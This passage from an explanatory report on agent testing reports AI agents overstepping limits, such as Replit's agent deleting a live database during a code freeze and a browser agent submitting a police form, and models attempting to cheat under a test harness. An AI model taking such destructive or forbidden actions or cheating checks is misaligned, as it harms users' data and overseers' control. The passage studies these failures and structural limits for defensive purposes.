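Here *q* is the share of runs in which the model attempts a forbidden action, *b* is the share of those attempts that the harness blocks, and *h* is the share of runs in which an attempt succeeds. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* reports a small experiment by a security vendor in which a fixed policy at the tool call cut successful cheats by about 79% across five models instructed to cheat. If a block worked equally well in the hypothetical test, the worst model's rate would fall from 60% to about 13%, well above the best model's 1% with no extra block.

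When the harness blocks an action completely, *b* is 1 and the choice of model no longer affects that action. The model matters most for actions that nobody has thought to block, such as the refund agent issuing store credit.

### Why the parts can pass when the whole fails

In both incidents, many of the parts worked and could have passed separate tests. Replit's database carried out a valid command, and the rollback function restored the data. In the police case, the browser tool filled in a form and the website accepted it.

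*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agentic systems and describes five mismatches between the assumptions of simple component testing and how agents behave. The last column applies the mismatches to the two incidents.

| Mismatch | Testing assumption | Problem in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same or an equivalent result | An agent may respect a freeze in one run and break it in the next |
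| Decomposition | Tests of components, plus some of their interactions, support claims about the whole | A valid command became harmful when the agent could reach live data during a freeze |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as exact inputs and outputs | "Perform example tasks" does not define which tasks are acceptable |
| Environment | Tests can use stable, controlled conditions | Randomly selected live pages included a police form |
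| Temporal | A system proved correct before launch stays correct | A new tool or model can undo an earlier result |

The decomposition mismatch best explains why component tests could miss these failures. Agents have too many possible interactions for engineers to test more than some of them. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of eight steps has 100 million (10⁸) possible sequences, before counting different inputs. A structural limit avoids much of this problem, because an agent with no access to production can't delete the live database in any of those sequences.

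Whole-system trials are still necessary for behaviour that no limit controls, but they can miss rare failures. An agent that respects a freeze in all 200 test sessions could still plausibly breach it in up to 1.5% of sessions, which would be 150 breaches a day on a platform with 10,000 similar sessions daily.

The five mismatches are Mirto and colleagues' own synthesis. The researchers compare agents with a deliberately simplified version of software testing, and they acknowledge that established practice is better. A good integration test, which checks how components work together, could have revealed that Replit's development agent could reach production.

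The review suggests that engineers will find the least help on whether a system remains valid over time. Only 14 of its 262 papers concern that question, while 105 mainly concern agents' behaviour. One person screened the papers and the review doesn't grade their quality, so these numbers show where researchers have worked, not how strong their evidence is. The shortage matters for Replit's fix because a new tool could give the agent back the access to production that the separation removed. The team would need to repeat the 100 staged attempts whenever it adds a tool with that access.
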